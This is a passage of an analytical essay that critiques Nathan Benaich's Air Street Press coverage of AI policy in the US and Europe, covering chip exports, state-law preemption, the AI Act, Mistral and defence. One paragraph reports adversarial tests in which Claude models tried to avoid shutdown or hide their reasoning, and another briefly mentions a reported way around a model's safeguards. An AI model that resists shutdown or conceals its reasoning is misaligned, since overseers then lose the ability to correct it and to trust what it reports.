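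These observations were reasonable for the models of 2024, but they gave little reason to relax about later ones. An agent that fails today because it is brittle may succeed after a year of engineering. The essay itself cites Amara's Law, that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term effects, and the second half of that law is a reason to prepare.

The essay also contradicts part of the Vance speech that Benaich loved. Air Street rejected the claim that AI safety was a ploy by big companies to capture regulation. It argued that if this were true, those companies would have supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have hurt their open-source competitors. Instead, they opposed it or lobbied to weaken it. This is good evidence against Vance's suspicion of incumbents, at least in this case, and Benaich could have used it in March.

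By July his research coverage was much less relaxed. Air Street Press reported that Claude models had tried to avoid shutdown or hide their reasoning in adversarial tests. Benaich concluded that these failures showed "how little resilience current alignment techniques afford", and that the question about misaligned behaviour was now "when, and how quietly?" In August he ended the news section by asking whether existing institutions could adapt fast enough to govern AI. He didn't connect either passage to Vance's speech or say what governments should do.

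### Chip exports and state laws

Two of the year's largest policy fights barely featured in the newsletter. The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in its final days, dividing countries into three tiers with different limits on exports of AI chips and models. Axios reported that NVIDIA and Microsoft fought the rule as a threat to innovation and growth. The January issue's politics and hardware sections don't mention it. The Commerce Department announced the rule's repeal on 12 May, three days before it was due to take effect, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* (2025). Benaich had sent his May issue the day before, and the July and August issues don't discuss the repeal.

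The reversal changed chip exports less than the headlines suggested. Just Security explained that older rules still required approval for every chip sale to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and that licences came slowly. In early November, Benaich wrote that the US had given only preliminary approval for about 18,000 NVIDIA chips for Saudi Arabia because of concerns about the kingdom's ties to China. Later that month, the Commerce Department authorized the export of 35,000 Blackwell processors to the Emirati company G42.

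The December issue reported that Washington had blocked sales of NVIDIA's B30A chip to China, and described a hardware world split in two. Within two weeks, NVIDIA had approval to sell China its H200, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* described as a high-end accelerator. The split may still happen, since China was pushing its own data centres away from American chips, but US policy was less settled than Benaich made it sound.

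The other fight was over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. House Republicans backed it, reportedly along with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and argued that 50 sets of rules would stifle innovation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 40 state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators among the opponents. In the Senate, supporters first tied the ban to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed to a five-year version, but withdrew her support because there was no federal privacy law to replace the state laws, according to FGS Global (2025). The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

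Benaich's July issue came out 12 days later. It has several paragraphs on congressional hearings about mandatory safety reports and licences for the largest models, and Benaich regrets the "absence of a coherent US regulatory framework". But the news sections don't mention the vote. The omission is strange because the ban was the most direct attempt yet to settle who would regulate AI in the US.

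The idea soon returned, but Congress kept it out of the annual defence bill in December, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). Trump then signed an order that used federal funding and lawsuits against state AI laws. The order had its first success in April 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, the Justice Department joined the case, and a court stopped enforcement within weeks, as Jung recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Colorado's lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement.

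### The Action Plan and Genesis

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Benaich's August summary gets much of it wrong. The plan tells NIST, the US standards institute, to revise its risk framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but Benaich wrote that it made federal agencies adopt the framework. He also reported "transparency obligations for frontier models", but the plan has the government evaluate models in partnership with their developers. He singled out immigration reform as perhaps the plan's most critical element, though the plan contains none.

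His description would fit Biden's 2023 order better than Trump's plan. It also leaves out how the plan treats the states. Jenner & Block, another law firm, pointed out that the plan would deny federal AI funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations", which revived part of the ban the Senate had just rejected.

CSET noted that three executive orders accompanied the 23-page plan. They covered ideological bias in AI models the government buys, data-centre permits, and exports of American AI. The annual *State of AI Report* gave a better account in October. According to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, the report described an "America-first" strategy of keeping US technology from rivals, supplying it to allies, and speeding up data-centre permits.

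In December Benaich praised the Genesis Mission, which Trump had launched by executive order on 24 November. He described its two pillars as building AI data centres next to new nuclear and renewable power plants, and opening the government's scientific data to AI. He wrote "Yes, we love this" about the second.

Benaich described the second pillar accurately. The order requires the Energy Department to build a platform for scientists and set research challenges, with partners including NVIDIA and AMD, according to FGS Global (2025). Mintz (2025) also called it a national research and development initiative. The first pillar seems to come from the department's separate efforts to put data centres and power plants on federal land, but Benaich presented the two as one strategy. He also didn't mention that the White House had just paused a draft of the order against state laws, the more controversial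 AI order that month.

### From deregulation to control over releases

By mid-2026 the Trump administration, which had scrapped Biden's reporting rule, was intervening in the release of individual models. In June Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement.

On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to restrict its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US citizens. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it shut both models down worldwide at 90 minutes' notice. TechSpot called the order the first use of US export controls on an AI model. According to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), the government cited national security, and Fable was a version of Mythos with added safeguards for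 public use. The dispute concerned a reported way around those safeguards. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* said it was still unclear whether officials were acting on security concerns, dislike of Anthropic or both, but expressed hope that the confusion would lead to clearer rules. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If the government can hold back a model or have it withdrawn, developers need its consent in practice, whatever the June order says about licensing.

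On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which set out voluntary commitments they had made with Trump. Biden's order had asked developers for their test results, but Trump's government now wanted access to models before release. It had also shown that it could take a model off the market in an afternoon.

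## Why did it think Europe was falling behind, and was it right?

Benaich thought throughout 2025 that Europe was falling behind in AI, but his explanation changed. In January, he and Chalmers mostly blamed European politicians and the EU AI Act. By November he was writing more about capital, energy costs and slow customers, which explain the gap better.

### The Competitiveness Compass

The January argument was a response to the Competitiveness Compass, a plan from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said only 13.5% of EU businesses were using AI, and promised a programme called Apply AI to change that. In the January issue on Air Street Press, Benaich and Chalmers called the plan "backwards", arguing that nearly all serious AI vendors were American, that several of them withheld their best products from Europe because of the AI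 Act, and that buying American AI would not make Europe less dependent.

The point about dependence is good. The Compass promised both higher productivity and fewer dependencies, but a German manufacturer that buys an American model may become both more productive and more dependent. Still, that drawback doesn't justify avoiding AI. European AI companies also need customers willing to buy AI. In November Benaich himself listed "slow buyers" among Europe's problems, which is close to the Commission's original complaint.

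The claim about vendors was roughly true of the most capable models but too sweeping for AI as a whole. In the December issue, Air Street Press called the quality of FLUX.2, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, "unmatched" for the price.

The 13.5% figure comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and covers firms with at least ten employees in 2024. It rose to 20.0% in 2025. National figures that year ranged from 42.0% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania, although the same AI Act applies in both countries. The law therefore can't explain much of the difference in adoption within Europe.

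### What the AI Act did

Benaich and Chalmers gave no example of a product that the AI Act had kept out of Europe, and the best-known delays up to then involved other laws. In 2024 Apple held back Apple Intelligence features and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Meta postponed its AI assistant that year after Ireland's data-protection regulator objected to Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts. The AI Act may have made companies more cautious, but none of its duties applied until 2 February 2025, the day the January issue came out.

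The issue also misdescribed what began that day as a "prohibition on certain high-risk AI systems". The Act treats prohibited practices and high-risk systems separately. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) gives social scoring and predictive policing as examples of banned uses, and credit scoring and the evaluation of educational outcomes as examples of high-risk ones. Companies may sell high-risk systems if they meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. The high-risk rules are more likely to hold start-ups back, because many want to sell software to banks and schools but few want to build social scoring systems.

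Those rules had not yet taken effect, and the EU later postponed them, as the newsletter AI Breakfast (2026) reported. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) gives the date for general-purpose models.

| Part of the Act | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Transparency and copyright policies | 2 August 2025 |
| Labelling | Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
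| High-risk systems | Credit scoring | 2027–2028, originally from August 2026 |

The Act is also a poor answer to a question that Benaich and Chalmers asked in January: why had Europe, with its own talent and limited resources, not produced a model as good as DeepSeek's? The duties for general-purpose models began more than six months after R1's release. The strictest of them cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and DeepSeek's training was probably well below that. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For R1's base model, V3-Base, this gives:

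6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold, and R1's reinforcement learning added relatively little. The Commission can apply the strictest duties to smaller models too, but a European lab copying DeepSeek's approach would not have faced them automatically.

Britain is a useful comparison because, as Benaich and Chalmers pointed out, it "doesn't suffer from the EU AI Act". Britain's AI Opportunities Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, endorsed, called for more computing capacity, "AI Growth Zones" with fewer obstacles to building data centres, changes to procurement and skilled immigration, and a body called UK Sovereign AI to work with private companies. Benaich and Chalmers praised the plan's ambition but found it short on detail, and warned that earlier British technology units had "withered on the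 vine" because leaders lost interest.

But Britain had not produced a company like DeepSeek either. In June 2025 Huang called the country the largest AI ecosystem without its own infrastructure. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, described that criticism as somewhat self-serving, since Britain would mostly fill any new data centres with NVIDIA's chips. Even so, Britain had much the same problem as its neighbours, despite having plenty of researchers and no AI Act.

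The best evidence against the Act came from European companies. In 2023 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, objected to regulating general-purpose models instead of their uses, writing that "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In July 2025 Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Airbus, BNP Paribas, Philips and other companies asked the Commission to delay enforcement by two years, according to Innovative Initiatives' *Monthly Trend Scanner* (2025). They argued that ambiguous and inconsistent rules could damage Europe's competitiveness. Companies usually prefer fewer rules, but these included some of the "home-grown winners" that Benaich wanted Europe to support.

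In the November issue, Air Street Press (2025) reported that the EU was considering a pause in parts of the AI Act "amid pressure from U.S. Big Tech". The Commission formally proposed the delay on 19 November, but the policy section of Benaich's December issue covers only the US and China.

### Mistral and the missing European DeepSeek

In January, Benaich and Chalmers wrote that the hype had faded around Mistral, the French lab that had been Europe's great hope in 2023. They cited reports of "sluggish uptake and mounting investor skepticism" and noted that DeepSeek had undercut its main selling point, efficiency. But they reported that Mistral was still releasing models, including Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model that was competitive with much larger ones.

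This was fair at the time but was soon out of date. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, about double its 2024 valuation. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, led the round. In February 2026 Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral's annualized revenue had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Mistral also confirmed that it planned to make €1 billion of capital investment in 2026, and it separately committed to a €1.2 billion data centre in Sweden, according to The Next Web (2026).

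Mistral had recovered as a business, but it had not caught up with the leading American labs. OpenAI's annualized revenue in August 2025 was already about 30 times Mistral's six months later.

A lack of technical skill doesn't explain why Europe had no DeepSeek. In May, Air Street Press credited Mistral's 2023 work with helping to revive the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek's V3-Base also uses. In this design, a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's resources were small only compared with those of the largest American labs. Its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought thousands of NVIDIA chips before the US restricted them and could pay for years of research without outside investors, while Mistral had to keep raising venture capital and winning customers.

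### China's hospitals and Europe's press releases

In the March issue, Air Street Press quoted a Financial Times report on how quickly Chinese institutions had adopted DeepSeek's models. All the major cloud providers, at least six carmakers, and several local governments and hospitals had deployed them. At one public hospital in Hubei, managers had told doctors to use DeepSeek as an arbiter when two of them disagreed about a patient's treatment. Benaich contrasted this with Europe's approach of "drafting press releases about competitiveness".

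The newsletter contrasts what Chinese institutions did with what European politicians wrote. Comparing AI use in Chinese and European hospitals would have been more informative. Fast adoption also does not show that the technology is working well. The Hubei rule is worrying because a language model can sound confident when it is wrong about a patient, and a doctor may find it hard to overrule a model that the hospital's leadership has chosen as arbiter.

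Benaich's praise for China is also hard to reconcile with the January issue, which mocked the Commission for wanting more firms to use AI. He could reply that China was adopting R1, a Chinese model, while Europe would be adopting American ones. But R1's weights were public, so a European hospital could run it without an American AI vendor.

The newsletter also set out its main remedies in March. Benaich wanted governments to buy from new suppliers faster and with significant budgets, replace decaying infrastructure, attract and keep skilled immigrants, and make it easier to form companies around university inventions. He also wanted more home-grown defence companies. None of these remedies requires a change to the AI Act. In a later essay, he wrote that too many universities try to extract value from the companies their research creates.

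### Capital, markets and energy

The strongest alternative to the January explanation is that Europe's problems are older and broader than its AI rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, makes this case in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), blaming the lack of a true single market for digital services, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws that discourage risk-taking, and a failure to attract enough foreign talent. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reached similar conclusions for the Commission in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). He found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and that almost 30% of the billion-dollar start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad.

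Both the timing and the funding figures support this view. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, a decade before the AI Act became law. In *Europe has the talent and funding to win at AI*, published in Fortune, Pärson (2026), a partner at the venture firm Northzone, reported that European AI companies raised a record $21.8 billion in 2025, up 58% in a year. Europe matched the US in early-stage funding, he wrote, but had only a sixth as much in the later stages. If regulation were the main obstacle, it would probably put off early investors too.

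Regulation still has some effect. Draghi criticized EU technology rules too, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk part of the AI Act. In the economics journal Intereconomics, Finger argued that the Act made it harder for European businesses to compete. Finger also found that America's ten most valuable AI companies were worth about 19 times as much as Europe's top ten, but the Act was too new to have caused most of that gap.

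Energy costs explain Europe's shortage of data centres better than its lack of a DeepSeek. Training V3-Base took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. At roughly one kilowatt per chip and €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about €420,000, which any serious lab could afford. Serving millions of users takes far more power. France may have an advantage here. Evans (2026) reports that SoftBank announced a plan to spend up to €75 billion on data centres there, partly because of the country's nuclear electricity.

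By November, Benaich largely agreed with the rival explanation. He wrote that high energy costs, slow buyers and a shortage of national champions were holding Europe back, and that the Apply AI programme risked being "symbolic rather than transformative" without "vastly greater capital and faster regulatory reform". He still considered regulation a problem, but no longer the main one.

In that passage, he described Apply AI as a €1 billion strategy "alongside a broader €1.1B package", but he probably counted the same money twice, since Reuters had reported the plan as worth $1.1 billion. He also compared this public programme with the hundreds of billions that companies were investing in the US and Asia. It would be fairer to compare those investments with private investment in Europe, such as the €109 billion that Macron promoted in Paris. Europe would still be behind, but by much less.

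### Defence

Benaich's most detailed advice was on defence, a sector in which Air Street invests. In spring 2025, Air Street Press' *Our investment in Polar Mist* described a "sea change" in European thinking after US leaders hinted that they might withdraw some US forces. The Commission's ReArm Europe plan aimed to raise more than €800 billion, but only €150 billion was to come from EU-backed loans. The rest depended on national governments spending more.

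In June, Air Street Press' *Britain's Defence Strategy* (2025) welcomed the UK's defence review, especially its plan to spend 10% of the equipment budget on new technology. The firm had submitted proposals to the review and was pleased to see some of them included. But the firm thought the government should have created an independent procurement agency, set firm dates for helping start-ups with security clearances, and offered more long-term capital. The essay also set five tests for mid-2026, including a working clearance system and a defence AI fund that was already investing, which made its advice easier to check than most of the newsletter's.

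The newsletter itself was less consistent. In May Benaich wrote that Europe was "no longer just talking about autonomy—it's fielding it". His two examples were NATO's purchase of Maven, a command system from the American company Palantir, and a family of strike drones that Delian, an Air Street company, had only just unveiled. He called the combination "politically independent", which is hard to reconcile with relying on an American company for battle management.

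In August, Air Street Press praised the Pentagon for offering AI labs contracts worth up to $200 million each, and complained that European governments weren't sending similar signals. Three months later, Benaich reported that Germany was preparing drone contracts worth up to €900 million for Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall. He took this as a sign that European procurement was "finally moving faster with real money attached". The deals still needed approval from a parliamentary committee, but he was right about the trend. *Defense Drone Startups Take Off* (Global Finance, 2025) reported an estimate that EU defence investment would reach about €130 billion in 2025, up from €106 billion in 2024.

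Production was slower to respond. Air Street Press' *Europe woke up from its security slumber at Munich in 2025* (2026) found that German domestic defence orders had roughly doubled between 2025 and early 2026, while sales rose about 25% and industrial production barely grew. The essay partly blamed established contractors for spending $5 billion on dividends and share buybacks. A reader replied that the companies were acting rationally, because short contracts and uncertain volumes made new factories too risky. This seems right, and it strengthens Benaich's case for procurement reform. The German Marshall Fund's *A Window of Opportunity or a Window of Vulnerability?* added that without joint purchasing, countries might waste much of the money on duplicate projects.

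### Dependence on American AI

In June 2025 Benaich returned to the subject of dependence in a Fortune op-ed, which Air Street Press republished as *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding. The reality is closer to digital colonialism*. He argued that a national model running on American chips and software gave a country little independence, and that rivals would soon overtake the model anyway, as DeepSeek had overtaken Mistral. He wanted countries to invest in expert data, open-source tools and "good enough" chips instead.

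Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, later agreed about the chips. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe", he said in *‘Getting control where we can’* (2026).

A year after the op-ed, Benaich put much more value on a country having its own model. The US had just ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to Fable, and Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* argued that Europe depended on AI that its supplier could take away. Benaich conceded that Europe couldn't match American spending, but wrote that a sovereign country needs a credible model "of its own, on its own soil", even if it isn't the best. He didn't mention that he had called such projects symbolic the year before.

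The later view is more convincing on this point, because export controls on chips could stop Mistral from expanding but would not switch off the models it was already running in Europe.
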